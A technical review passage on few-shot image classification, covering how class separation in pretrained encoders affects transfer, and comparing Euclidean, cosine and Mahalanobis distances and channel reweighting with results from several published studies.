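R² = 1 − (average cosine distance within classes) / (average cosine distance between all images).

R² is 1 if every class has shrunk to a point and the points differ, and 0 if images of the same class are no closer together than any others. It is closely related to V. For embeddings of length one and many classes of equal size, R² is the share of the total variance that lies between the class means, and the average squared distance between two means is about twice the between-class variance. The average variance within a class divided by the average squared distance between means is therefore about (1 − R²)/(2R²).

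The next table shows five of the nine losses. Softmax is the standard classification loss, and cosine softmax is the kind Baseline++ uses. Accuracies are in percent. The bird, car and pet columns use a linear classifier, except the last, which uses nearest neighbours.

| Training loss | Class separation (R²) | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Pets | Cars, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
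| Softmax | 0.349 | 77.0 | 55.4 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 28.9 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 27.3 |
| Logit penalty | 0.601 | 77.7 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 22.4 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 45.4 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 19.0 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 21.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 9.1 |

Standard softmax had the lowest ImageNet accuracy and the least separated classes of all nine losses, but its embeddings transferred best to most of the datasets. The rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy with a linear classifier was −0.93. By the conversion above, the ratio on the source classes is about 0.93 for softmax and about 0.09 for squared error. The squared-error encoder, whose source clusters were ten times tighter, was 45 points worse on cars than the softmax encoder.

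Because the nine losses differ in many ways, Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature by which cosine softmax divides all similarities. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, while class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. At a temperature of 0.01, separation was only 0.236 and accuracy on cars was 62.9%, higher than with standard softmax. This is much better evidence that separation itself, or something that closely accompanies it, lowers accuracy on new classes. It also supports Chen and colleagues' suspicion that Baseline++ lost accuracy on birds because its training reduced the spread within source classes.

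Tighter clusters helped when the encoder had already been trained on the target classes. Kornblith and colleagues relearned the ImageNet classes from 40,000 images that the networks had not trained on, and the encoders with the greatest separation did much better than the softmax ones. Encoders with slightly more separation than softmax also did slightly better on the pets in the table, where 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that the encoders with greater separation have overfitted to the source classes rather than to the source images.

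The differences between the encoders nearly disappeared when the whole network was fine-tuned. On cars, networks trained with each of the nine losses scored between 91.2% and 91.8%. Their internal representations were also very similar except in roughly the last third of the layers. The earlier layers seem to keep most of the information needed to distinguish the new classes, which is consistent with the large gains from fine-tuning whole networks on the bird tasks.

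This is limited evidence about prototypes, for two reasons. The eight main target collections are all ordinary photographs, though an additional test on chest X-rays gave similar results. More importantly, the new classifiers had full training sets. A classifier with thousands of examples can ignore variation it doesn't need, but in a few-shot task the same variation moves the prototypes away from their classes. Somewhat tighter clusters might therefore be worth having when examples are few.

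Few-shot studies disagree about whether greater separation between classes improves accuracy, as Kornblith and colleagues note. Goldblum's team found that increasing separation raised few-shot accuracy on miniImageNet and on small photographs from CIFAR-100. Liu's team found that a change to the cosine softmax loss lowered separation and raised accuracy. The best amount of clustering probably depends on how closely the new classes resemble the old ones. In Goldblum's tests, both came from the same dataset, where the resemblance is greatest.

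In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained networks on a hundred ImageNet classes, with a small extra network, called a projector, between the encoder and the classifier. They then fitted new classifiers to eight other datasets, once on the encoder's output and once on the projector's, which was more collapsed. In a 17-layer network, the average error was 41.85% from the encoder and 66.36% from the projector. The projector's error was also higher in an 18-layer ResNet, by 15 points, and in a small vision transformer, by 11 points.

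This comparison is weaker than the temperature test because later and earlier layers differ in more than their degree of collapse. Harun and colleagues also tried to prevent collapse in the encoder by penalising embeddings that lie too close to their nearest neighbour. Their complete method, which includes this penalty, lowered the average transfer error by 7.7 points in the 17-layer network, but by only 1.7 in the ResNet and hardly at all in the transformer. Much of the 7.7-point gain may come from another part of the method, which replaces batch normalisation with group normalisation. That change lowered the 17-layer network's error by 10.1 points and also reduced collapse.

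### How many directions the embeddings use

Tight clustering also affects how many directions of the embedding space carry variation. In *Spatial Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Classification*, Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020) trained an encoder on miniImageNet with the standard classification loss and applied principal component analysis to its embeddings. This method finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first 30 directions accounted for 80% of the variance. Ouali and colleagues conclude that the loss preserves only the minimum information needed to separate the training classes, and that the encoder responds to few visual structures.

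The figure of 30 is not a direct measure of neural collapse. If the 64 training classes had collapsed completely onto an even simplex, their embeddings would vary equally in 63 directions, and 51 of those would be needed to account for 80% of the variance. If the analysis covered the 20 test classes instead, complete collapse would leave only 19 directions.

The remaining 20% of the variance can also hold useful information, such as the difference between two bird species. That difference would have little effect on squared Euclidean distance, because large differences in thirty other directions would contribute much more.

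Ouali and colleagues give further evidence that the dominant directions are the wrong ones for new classes. When they looked up the nearest neighbours of miniImageNet test images among the other test images, many of the neighbours showed unrelated things. Maps of which parts of each image influenced a classifier suggested that features learned for the training classes, such as those of beer bottles, still dominated. To address this, they add a loss that compares matching parts of images and then train a second time to make the clusters less compact. Their reason is that test tasks may differ considerably from training tasks, for example when an encoder trained on general categories has to distinguish fine subclasses.

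### Choosing the layout in advance

If training arranges the source classes into a simplex anyway, a designer can put them there from the start. *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks* (2019) describes a method of this kind:

1. Before training, place one point per source class on a sphere, and move the points by gradient descent until they are spread as evenly as possible.
2. Assign each class to one point, which is its prototype from then on.
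3. Train the network to turn each image's output towards the prototype of its class, as measured by cosine similarity.

Unlike a ProtoNet's prototypes, these are not averages of image embeddings, so training has to move the embeddings to them.

Fixing the prototypes at evenly spread points removes the risk that two source classes end up with prototypes crowded together. However, C prototypes can all be equally far apart only if the space has at least C − 1 dimensions. On a circle, which is a sphere in two dimensions, ten evenly spread prototypes are each 36 degrees from their nearest neighbours and 180 degrees from the one opposite. Which class gets which point then matters, because it is harder for a network to send cats and dogs to opposite sides than to keep them close. *Hyperspherical Classification with Dynamic Label-to-Prototype Assignment* (2024) keeps the points fixed but changes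 which class is assigned to each one during training. This method had the best accuracy in the paper's comparisons when there were fewer dimensions than classes.

Like the ProtoNet loss, this method does not constrain where the target classes fall. Leaving a few points vacant for future classes would not help by itself, because no training image would teach the encoder to map anything near them. Only labelled target images can do that, and using them means fine-tuning the encoder. At test time, a few-shot classifier also computes new prototypes from the support set, so the even spacing of the original ones no longer matters.

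A perfectly enforced layout could even make new classes harder to separate. Suppose the encoder maps every image exactly to one of the source points. New classes then differ only in the proportion of their images that land on each point. If 60% of the images of one skin lesion land on the point for jellyfish and 40% on the point for spider webs, and images of another lesion divide equally between the two, no classifier can tell the lesions apart more than 55% of the time. Real encoders do not collapse unfamiliar images this completely, but stronger enforcement brings them closer to doing so.

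Harun and colleagues fixed the weights of their projector in a simplex pattern instead of training them, which made its output more collapsed. This also lowered the error on the source classes from 15.10% to 12.62% and made it easier to recognise that an image belonged to none of them. But on the eight other datasets, the output of this fixed projector did much worse than the encoder's. The projector also comes later in the network than the encoder, and the comparison does not separate the effect of that position from the effect of the simplex.

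Seven of those datasets contain photographs and one contains artistic renderings, and the new classifiers were trained on full training sets, so this was not a few-shot test in a distant domain either.

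## When classes spread unequally: Euclidean against Mahalanobis distance

Squared Euclidean distance suits classes that spread equally in all directions. Training on the source classes does not ensure that classes in a new domain will spread this way. Mahalanobis distance allows for stretched classes, but the program has to estimate the stretching from the very little data in a few-shot task.

### The cost of stretched classes

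Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have known means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance matrix Σ, and let δ = μ₁ − μ₂. A query from the first class has the embedding μ₁ + e, where e is its random deviation from the mean. The error rate of the nearest-mean rule follows in three steps:

1. The query is closer to the wrong mean when ‖δ + e‖² < ‖e‖², which simplifies to δᵀe < −‖δ‖²/2.
2. The number δᵀe is Gaussian, with mean zero and variance δᵀΣδ.
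3. The error rate is therefore Φ(−‖δ‖² / (2√(δᵀΣδ))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The squared Mahalanobis distance from z to a prototype c is (z − c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − c). Computing it amounts to multiplying every embedding by Σ^(−1/2) and then using squared Euclidean distance. The multiplication makes both classes spherical with variance 1, and the squared distance between their means becomes δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. Putting these values into the first formula gives an error of

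Φ(−½√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)).

No classifier can do better on these two classes, because the nearest-mean rule is the best one for spherical classes.

Suppose the class means differ by δ = (2, 2). If Σ is the identity matrix, both formulas give an error of Φ(−√2), or 7.9%. If the variance of the first coordinate changes to 16 and that of the second to 0.25, the squared distance between the means is still 8, but δᵀΣδ is 4 × 16 + 4 × 0.25 = 65, so the Euclidean error is Φ(−0.50), about 31%. Since δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is 4/16 + 4/0.25 = 16.25, the Mahalanobis error is Φ(−2.02), about 2.2%.

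Euclidean distance does badly here because it gives both coordinates equal weight. A classifier that used only the second coordinate would have an error of 2.3%, and adding the noisy first coordinate at full weight makes the error more than ten times as large. Mahalanobis distance gives squared differences in the first coordinate 1/64 as much weight as those in the second. Suppose the class means are at (0, 0) and (2, 2) and a query falls at (5, 0.2). Its squared Euclidean distances to the means are 25.0 and 12.2, so it is assigned to the second class, while its squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.7 and 13.5, which would place it in the first.

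Euclidean distance works as well as Mahalanobis distance if the means differ only along one of the axes of the stretch. With the same Σ, both distances give an error of 2.3% for δ = (0, 2) and 40% for δ = (2, 0). Mahalanobis distance helps when the line between the means runs at an angle to those axes.

An encoder can learn to make the two distances equivalent for its source classes. If all classes share a covariance, Mahalanobis distance is a linear map followed by Euclidean distance, and a network can build that map into its last layer. Snell and colleagues tried learning a separate variance for each dimension and class and saw no improvement, which they took as a sign that the encoder was flexible enough without it. But they tested the encoder on the same kind of images it was trained on. In a new domain, Euclidean distance may fit the classes less well, leaving more for a covariance estimated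 from the target support set to correct.

### Too few examples for a covariance matrix

A ResNet-18 embedding has 512 coordinates, so its covariance matrix contains 131,328 distinct entries. Five examples of a class vary around their mean in at most four directions. In the other 508 or more, the estimated variance is zero, and Mahalanobis distance would have to divide by it. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, ignores those directions, including any that separate the classes. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) gives the small number of directions in which examples vary as one reason the distance works poorly with five examples per class. The task in that paper is to detect sentences that belong to none of the known classes.

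Even where the estimated variance is not zero, it can be far too small. Suppose the true variance of a coordinate is 1, and the two examples of a class happen to have the values 1.0 and 1.1. The estimated variance is 0.005, so the distance gives this coordinate 200 times the weight it should have.

If the classes have similar covariances, it helps to pool their examples by subtracting each class's mean from its examples and estimating one covariance matrix from all the differences. These differences span at most 20 dimensions in a 5-way 5-shot task, and at most 400 in a task with a hundred classes and five examples each. With one example per class, every difference is zero, so the labelled examples contain no information about the spread within classes.

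### Simple CNAPS

Bateni, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification*, describe a few-shot classifier called Simple CNAPS that uses Mahalanobis distance in spite of these problems. It adapts an earlier system, CNAPS, in which a trained network turned class means into the weights of a linear classifier. For each new task, Simple CNAPS does the following:

1. A small network processes all the support images and averages the results into one vector that describes the task.
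2. Further networks turn this vector into a scale and a shift for every channel in each block of a ResNet-18 that was pretrained on ImageNet.
3. The ResNet, with these scales and shifts in place, computes embeddings of the support and query images.
4. The program computes a mean and a covariance matrix for each class.
5. Each query goes to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance.

Training on 110,000 tasks tunes the networks in the first two steps to output scales and shifts that make the last step accurate. A new task then requires only one pass through these networks, without further training.

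For a class j with n support examples, the covariance matrix in step 4 is

Qⱼ = λΣⱼ + (1 − λ)Σ_task + βI, with λ = n/(n + 1).

Here Σⱼ is the covariance of the class's own examples, Σ_task is the covariance of all support examples regardless of class, I is the identity matrix and β is a positive constant. The term βI gives every direction some variance, so the matrix can always be inverted. The class's own covariance gets two thirds of the weight with two examples, five sixths with five, and nearly all of it with many. In the example with an estimated variance of 0.005, a task variance of 1 would raise the blended value to about 0.34 even without βI, so the coordinate would have three times its proper weight instead of 200 times.

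With one example per class, Simple CNAPS sets Σⱼ to zero, which leaves ½Σ_task + βI for every class. This matrix does not measure the spread within classes, because the support examples differ only between classes. Simple CNAPS still scored 82.16% on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, against 77.99% for CNAPS. The pretrained ResNet had probably trained on the test classes, which would inflate both figures. The improvement must come from something other than measured within-class spread, such as training the encoder together with the new distance or dropping the trained classifier.

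Using a different matrix for each class also makes the boundaries curved and may bias the classifier toward widely spread classes. For Gaussian classes with different covariances, the best rule adds ½ log det Qⱼ to half the squared distance, which penalizes widely spread classes. Simple CNAPS leaves this term out. For example, if one class on a line has mean 0 and variance 1 and another has mean 2 and variance 100, a query at −1 has half squared distances of 0.5 and 0.045, so it is assigned to the wide class. Adding the missing term changes the scores to 0.5 and 2.35, so the query is assigned to the narrow class.

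### The comparison on Meta-Dataset

Bateni and colleagues trained Simple CNAPS on eight of the ten datasets in Meta-Dataset. They tested it on new classes from those eight and on five other datasets: traffic signs, COCO, handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then repeated the experiment with Euclidean distance in place of Mahalanobis distance. They also tested both distances on the plain pretrained ResNet, without the scales and shifts from step 2. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

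| Encoder | Distance | Eight training datasets, new classes | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the task | Squared Euclidean | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| Adapted to the task | Mahalanobis | 73.8 | 69.7 |
| Adapted to the task | Mahalanobis without Σ_task | 73.5 | 69.6 |
| Not adapted | Squared Euclidean | 55.3 | 61.8 |
| Not adapted | Mahalanobis | 56.0 | 64.8 |
| Not adapted | Mahalanobis without Σ_task | 52.3 | 61.7 |

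With the adapted encoder, Mahalanobis distance was more accurate than Euclidean distance on all 13 datasets. It added 2.1 points on average for the datasets used in training and 3.4 points for the others. The largest gain, 5.0 points, was on traffic signs, which look least like the training images. The gain was 0.6 points on aircraft and 0.8 on handwritten characters.

The lower half of the table shows that unfamiliar domains alone do not explain why Mahalanobis distance helps more on the second group. The unadapted ResNet had trained only on ImageNet, so nearly all the datasets in both groups were new to it, yet Mahalanobis distance still gained 3.0 points on the second group and only 0.7 on the first. Another possible cause is the number of classes. MNIST and CIFAR-10, two of the five datasets in the second group, have only ten each, which probably leaves more labelled examples per class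 for estimating the covariance.

Adapting the encoder raised Euclidean accuracy by 16.4 points on the training datasets and 4.5 on the others, more than changing the distance did in either group. It also made blending Σ_task with the class covariances less important. Leaving out Σ_task lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points with the adapted encoder, but by more than three points with the unadapted one. With the unadapted encoder, class covariances alone also did worse than Euclidean distance on the training datasets. Bateni and colleagues suggest that the adaptation itself learns to even out the variances and remove correlations.

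Quantities computed from the target support set also transferred better than trained modules. The original CNAPS scored 4.2 points below Simple CNAPS on the training datasets and 9.9 points below it on the others. When Bateni and colleagues added a trained network that remapped the embeddings before the distance calculation, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on the training datasets and 2.6 on the others. They suspect the network overfitted the training datasets.

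### Cosine distance and the number of examples

Classes can also differ in their total amount of spread, which causes a separate problem when examples are few. On average, the squared Euclidean distance from a query of class i to its own n-shot prototype is tr(Σᵢ) + tr(Σᵢ)/n. To the prototype of class j it is

‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + tr(Σᵢ) + tr(Σⱼ)/n.

The noise terms cancel if the total variances are equal. But suppose class i has a total variance of 9 and class j a total variance of 1, with a squared distance of 4 between their means. At one shot, a query from class i is at an average squared distance of 18 from its own prototype and 14 from class j's, because the noise in a single example increases the wide class's average squared distance from all queries, including its own. With five examples, the figures are 10.8 and 13.2.

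Cosine distance ignores length, which reduces this problem without removing it. But Snell and colleagues found it much less accurate than Euclidean distance on miniImageNet. With 20 classes per training episode and the same number of examples in training and testing, cosine distance scored 43.63% at one shot and 51.48% at five, while Euclidean distance scored 49.17% and 68.20%.

In *Diagnosing and Remedying Shot Sensitivity with Cosine Few-Shot Learners*, Wertheimer, Tang and Hariharan (2022) studied how accuracy changes when the number of examples per class differs between training and testing. They trained ProtoNets and two newer methods with 4, 8, 16 or 32 examples per class, and tested each with 1 to 32. To measure sensitivity to the mismatch, they subtracted the average for each test condition and for each network from the accuracies, then took the range of the remaining values. For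 ProtoNets with a four-layer encoder, this range was between 7.3 and 14.9 points with Euclidean distance and between 1.4 and 2.1 with cosine. With a 12-layer encoder, it was at most 1.2 points with Euclidean distance, so cosine had little left to improve.

Wertheimer and colleagues also replaced the support images of 1-shot tasks. For networks trained with 32 examples per class, 32% of predictions stayed the same with Euclidean distance and 51% with cosine. They explain that cosine boundaries always pass through the origin, so they have less room to move when the examples change. This restriction is useful with few examples but becomes arbitrary with many. Across all their settings, cosine gained an average of 3.2 points at one shot and lost about one point at high shot.

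The two studies are compatible, partly because they measured different things. The full results of Snell and colleagues also show the steadiness that the later study found. Their cosine network was less accurate than their Euclidean one, but its accuracy on 5-shot tests barely changed, from 51.48% to 51.34%, when it was trained with one example instead of five. The same change lowered Euclidean accuracy from 68.20% to 62.66%.

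A missing scale factor probably explains much of the inaccuracy of cosine networks. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, and Snell and colleagues put it into the softmax unscaled. With 20 classes, the correct class could then get a probability of at most e/(e + 19e⁻¹), or 28%, even for a perfectly placed query, so training kept penalising embeddings that were already right. Wertheimer and colleagues remove this limit by multiplying the similarities by a learned scale. They also found that cosine networks do better when trained with more than four examples per class. Earlier comparisons usually trained and tested with one or five, so they would have missed most of the benefit.

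Switching to cosine only at test time is not enough, since accuracy depended mostly on the distance used in training. The choice may matter little for an encoder trained with neither rule. On miniImageNet, Karania and Maul's cosine classifier was only 0.13 points more accurate than their Euclidean prototypes. Wertheimer and colleagues tested only on new classes from the training dataset, so their results are not evidence that cosine is steadier in a new domain. If a new domain shifts all embeddings by the same vector, cosine predictions can change, while Euclidean predictions stay the same.

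### Covariance with pretrained encoders

Pretrained encoders make it possible to compare the two distances without training anything. *Knowledge Fermentation* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) used eight frozen encoders and 14 datasets, and each task included all of a dataset's classes, from 8 to 200 depending on the dataset. One baseline was linear discriminant analysis, which is the nearest-mean rule with Mahalanobis distance and one covariance matrix for all classes. The matrix was estimated by Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that blends the pooled covariance with a multiple of the identity and calculates the proportions from the data.

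| Examples per class | Images, Euclidean | Images, Mahalanobis | Text, Euclidean | Text, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 61.3 | 62.6 | 66.1 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| 8 | 73.2 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| 16 | 76.3 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 83.6 |

With one example per class, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance are identical because there is no within-class spread to measure. On images, Mahalanobis distance is ahead with two examples per class, and its lead grows to 5.2 points with sixteen. On text, it does worse than Euclidean distance until there are eight examples per class.

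The spread within text classes was nearly equal in all directions, so there was little to correct, and estimating the spread mostly added noise. Experiments with artificial data support this explanation, as shrinkage estimates lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 points when the true spread was the same in every direction. By contrast, CLIP's image embeddings vary almost a hundred times as much in a few directions as in a typical one. Mahalanobis distance raised average accuracy by 4.5 points for CLIP, more than for any other encoder.

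The gains were largest on the images least like everyday photographs. Averaged over encoders and numbers of examples, Mahalanobis distance added 5.3 points on blood cells, 4.4 and 3.5 on two satellite collections, and 3.0 on tissue slides. On the six collections of ordinary photographs and textures, it added between 0.3 and 2.6. This fits the idea that target classes in a distant domain have shapes that Euclidean distance handles badly. But logistic regression, which estimates no covariance, gained about as much on the same four datasets. So the results show that class means alone give lower accuracy than is possible in these domains, and that using covariance is one way to raise it.

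Better covariance estimates would raise accuracy further. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues' method shrinks only directions in which several groups of classes vary strongly. On a subset of the data, its accuracy averaged 69.6% over 2 to 16 shots. Using the covariance from the full training set raised the average to 72.7%, with a gain of 4.5 points at two shots. Using only the true variances along the directions the method had already estimated made no difference. The hard part is finding the directions of spread, which takes more examples than measuring the variance along a known direction.

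The classes also have to share those directions for pooling to work. The ten main directions estimated from all other classes accounted for 23% of a class's variance on average, compared with 36% for the class's own ten and 1.5% for ten random ones. A common covariance is therefore a useful approximation but not an accurate one. On proteins, *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?* (2026) found that the better choice depended on the dataset. A shared matrix was best for all five encoders on one dataset, and separate matrices were best for four of the five on another. Euclidean and cosine distance did far worse on both. With one encoder, Euclidean prototypes scored 13.0%, cosine 16.7% and a shared covariance matrix 61.0%. A matrix containing only the variances, without correlations, already reached 59.4%, so nearly all of that gain came from weighting the coordinates differently. (These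 were tests of learning classes in successive groups, not few-shot tasks.)

Covariance and cosine similarity can also be combined. In *Project and Mix*, Goswami, Magistri and colleagues (2026) rescale CLIP embeddings with a regularised covariance matrix and then compare their directions. This beat the plain nearest-mean rule on the three datasets where they compared classifiers in detail, which included satellite images. They describe the method as less effective with few examples, because the covariance estimate is unstable, and they combine it with a classifier that uses the class names.

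Another way to get more data is to use the unlabelled queries. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues assign these provisionally to classes, estimate the covariance from them as well, and repeat. On a subset of their data, this reached 59.7% accuracy at one shot, compared with 56.1% for the same procedure without the covariance. With the true classes of the unlabelled examples it would have reached 74.0%, so wrong provisional labels lowered accuracy far more than the covariance step raised it. The method also needs a batch of queries from the same task, so a program that must classify images one at a time cannot use it.

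## When the distance weights the wrong features

Squared Euclidean distance gives more weight to channels (coordinates of the embedding) with larger values. Doubling a channel's values quadruples its contribution to the distance. Training on the source classes sets these scales, and a ProtoNet keeps them when it is applied to traffic signs or diseased leaves. Mahalanobis distance corrects the scales using data from the target task. A fixed formula that uses no target data can also raise accuracy, which suggests that encoders scale channels poorly in similar ways across many new domains.

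### A fixed function for every channel

Luo, Xu and Xu (2022), in *Channel Importance Matters in Few-Shot Image Classification*, replaced each channel value λ of the support and query embeddings with

φ(λ) = 1 / lnᵏ(1/λ + 1), where k = 1.3 and φ(0) = 0.

They changed nothing else. The function requires non-negative values, which most convolutional networks produce. It keeps their order but narrows the ratios between them. For example, 0.1 is ten times as large as 0.01, but the function turns them into 0.32 and 0.14, a ratio of only 2.3. Large channels therefore lose weight relative to small ones.

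They tried this on 11 encoders and 19 test datasets, with 10,000 5-way 5-shot tasks per test. Averaged over the encoders, the gain ranged from 0.5 points on chest X-rays to 7.5 points on Omniglot's handwritten characters. The table shows some results for a ProtoNet with a 12-layer ResNet trained on miniImageNet. Plant Disease is the set of leaf photographs that Guo and colleagues call CropDiseases.

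| Test dataset | Accuracy without the function (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plant Disease | 73.3 | 7.9 |
| Omniglot | 77.6 | 7.8 |
| EuroSAT | 67.3 | 5.5 |
| Quick Draw | 60.2 | 5.4 |
| CUB (birds) | 57.0 | 3.0 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 36.8 | 2.9 |
| Held-out miniImageNet classes | 73.5 | 2.2 |
| Traffic signs | 64.8 | 2.2 |
| Aircraft | 31.3 | 1.6 |
| ChestX | 23.0 | 0.5 |

New miniImageNet classes gained more than aircraft did, and X-rays gained almost nothing, so the gain does not simply grow with distance from the source. Accuracy on X-rays was only three points above guessing, so there may have been few useful channels to strengthen.

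Training without labels can also produce badly scaled channels. An encoder trained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that uses no labels, gained 15.8 points on Omniglot and about nine on aircraft, traffic signs and fungi.

For conventionally trained encoders, however, the function helped only if training had rescaled the embeddings to the same length. The usual 12-layer ResNet outputs some negative values, so Luo and colleagues had to alter it to use the function. The unaltered network was more accurate before the function was applied, and a version of the function extended to negative values helped it much less. Some of the gains in the table may therefore only make up for accuracy lost through the alteration.

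### Gains only on unfamiliar data

The function might raise accuracy simply because it suits the nearest-mean rule, whatever the data. A power function, λᵏ, also raises accuracy, and earlier researchers had used it to make embeddings more Gaussian. If suiting the rule were the whole explanation, accuracy should also rise on the classes an encoder was trained to recognise.

To check, Luo and colleagues trained a conventional encoder on each of ten datasets and tested every encoder on all ten. Tests on an encoder's own dataset used new images of its training classes. The function raised accuracy only when the test dataset differed from the training dataset.

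This links the effect to the shift between training and test tasks, because each dataset was familiar to some encoders and unfamiliar to others. A peculiarity of the Plant Disease photographs, for example, would be present whichever encoder processed them. The simplest explanation is that an encoder's channel scales already suit its own classes, so flattening them doesn't help on those classes. High accuracy on familiar classes could limit any gain, but it would not explain why the function sometimes reduced accuracy.

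The main results show the same pattern. Accuracy fell in only six of the 209 combinations of encoder and test dataset, and all six used encoders trained on labelled ImageNet images. The test datasets in those six were miniImageNet, COCO, and collections of photographs and paintings, which resemble parts of ImageNet.

The tests on familiar data involved neither new classes nor new kinds of image, so the control cannot separate their effects. The 2.2-point gain on held-out miniImageNet classes suggests that new classes alone cause some of the problem.

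Adding a small constant to the function's output raised ProtoNet's accuracy slightly further, which makes it unclear whether these tests used plain Euclidean distance. A constant added to every channel of every embedding would cancel out of Euclidean distances, so either the classifier rescaled the embeddings first or only nonzero channels received the constant.

### The best weights for two known classes

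Luo and colleagues use "channel bias" to mean a mismatch between the size of an encoder's channels and their usefulness for the task. To measure it, they derived the channel sizes that best separate two classes.

Suppose the classes are equally common, their means are known exactly and the channels are uncorrelated. In each channel, let g be the difference between the class means, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of the two classes, and m the average of the two means. The classifier multiplies each channel by a number a and then applies the nearest-mean rule. All sums below run over the channels.

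1. Let e be the deviation of a query of class 1 from its class mean in a given channel. The query goes to the wrong class when −2Σa²ge > Σa²g².
2. The left side has mean zero and variance 4Σa⁴g²s₁². By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error is at most 4Σa⁴g²s₁² / (Σa²g²)².
3. Averaging over both classes limits the error rate to 2Σa⁴g²(s₁² + s₂²) / (Σa²g²)².
4. Channel values are not negative, so g² is at most 4m². Putting 4m² in place of g² in the numerator, and (s₁ + s₂)² in place of s₁² + s₂², gives the looser limit 8Σa⁴m²(s₁ + s₂)² / (Σa²g²)².
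5. This limit is lowest when a·m is proportional to |g| / (s₁ + s₂).

Multiplying a channel by a changes its average size from m to a·m. The formula makes this new size large when the class means are far apart in that channel compared with the spread within each class. The encoder determines m, so the correction a is the desired size divided by m.

The denominator contains standard deviations, not variances. The main text of the 2022 paper misleadingly puts the symbols for spread on the diagonal of the covariance matrix, where variances belong. But the proof squares these symbols, and the ratio is independent of the channel's units only if the denominator uses standard deviations.

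The result also depends on the loosening in step 4. Minimising the tighter limit in step 3 makes a² proportional to 1/(s₁² + s₂²), independent of g. These weights give Mahalanobis distance without the correlations, which is the best rule for Gaussian classes with equal variances when the means are exact. Luo and colleagues' "oracle" weights are therefore not optimal under the paper's assumptions. But they give little weight to channels in which the classes hardly differ, which helps when the program has to estimate the means.

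The paper illustrates the mismatch with two apple diseases, scab and black rot, and two of the 640 channels of a ProtoNet trained on miniImageNet. In the first channel, the class means differ by about 0.03 and the spreads are 0.13 and 0.11. In the second, the means differ by 0.13 and the spreads are 0.03 and 0.08. If the spreads are variances, as the paper calls them, the formula makes the second channel 6.6 times as large as the first. If they are standard deviations, which would fit the small channel values better, the factor is 9.5.

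Across whole datasets, the formula enlarged many small channels at least tenfold and shrank large ones to a fifth or less. Luo and colleagues measured the mismatch as the squared difference between actual and desired sizes, relative to the actual size. It averaged 0.42 on the training classes, 0.72 on held-out miniImageNet classes, and between 1.78 and 5.62 on nine other datasets. Average channel sizes changed from dataset to dataset, but not nearly enough. The pattern depends on the measure used. Absolute differences between individual tasks were no smaller on miniImageNet, but Luo and colleagues explain that these differences barely reflect changes in small channels.

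Correcting the channel sizes helped on all ten datasets. In two-class tasks with five examples per class, ProtoNet averaged 80.7% with the original channels, 83.1% with the fixed function and 87.7% with the sizes from the formula. On fungi, the formula raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. Rescaling cannot add information to an embedding, so the frozen encoder's embeddings must already have contained much of what distinguishes the fungi. On skin lesions, accuracy rose only from 65.7% to 69.1%, so badly weighted channels explain little of the difficulty there.

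These gains are larger than any real few-shot classifier could be expected to achieve, because the formula used means and spreads from the whole target dataset, including the query images, and used the labels to identify which channels separate each pair of classes.

### Why wrong weights matter most with few examples

A channel that carries no information about the classes is harmless if the prototypes are exact. Both prototypes have the same value in that channel, so it adds the same amount to both squared distances. Estimated prototypes can differ in that channel, so it can add more to one distance than to the other.

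Suppose two Gaussian classes have the same mean in channel 1 but means two standard deviations apart in channel 2. The noise in both channels has a standard deviation of 1. The encoder then multiplies channel 1 by 4 and channel 2 by 0.1, so a typical squared deviation is 1,600 times as large in the useless channel as in the useful one.

With exact means, the error rate is Φ(−1), or 15.9%, however the channels are scaled. With one example per class, the error rate is close to 50%. Giving both channels the same scale lowers it to about 29%, and dropping channel 1 lowers it to about 25%.

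Suppose that before scaling, the support example of class A is at (1, 0), the support example of class B is at (−1, 2), and a query from class B is at (0.5, 2). The query's squared distances are 4.25 to A and 2.25 to B, so the classifier correctly assigns it to B. After the encoder's scaling, the three points are at (4, 0), (−4, 0.2) and (2, 0.2), and the squared distances are 4.04 to A and 36 to B. The classifier now assigns the query to A because of a chance difference in the first channel, which contains no information about the class.

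With five examples per class, the error falls below 19% when the channels have equal scale, but it is still close to 50% at the encoder's scale. The encoder's scaling is so extreme that even 10,000 examples per class would leave the error above 40%. More examples would eventually fix the problem in this case, but the number needed depends on how badly the channels are weighted.

Under the tighter limit in step 3, the two channels should be scaled equally because they have the same noise. Luo and colleagues' formula instead gives channel 1 a weight of zero. The two scalings are equally accurate when the means are exact, but with one example per class, the zero weight is about four points more accurate.

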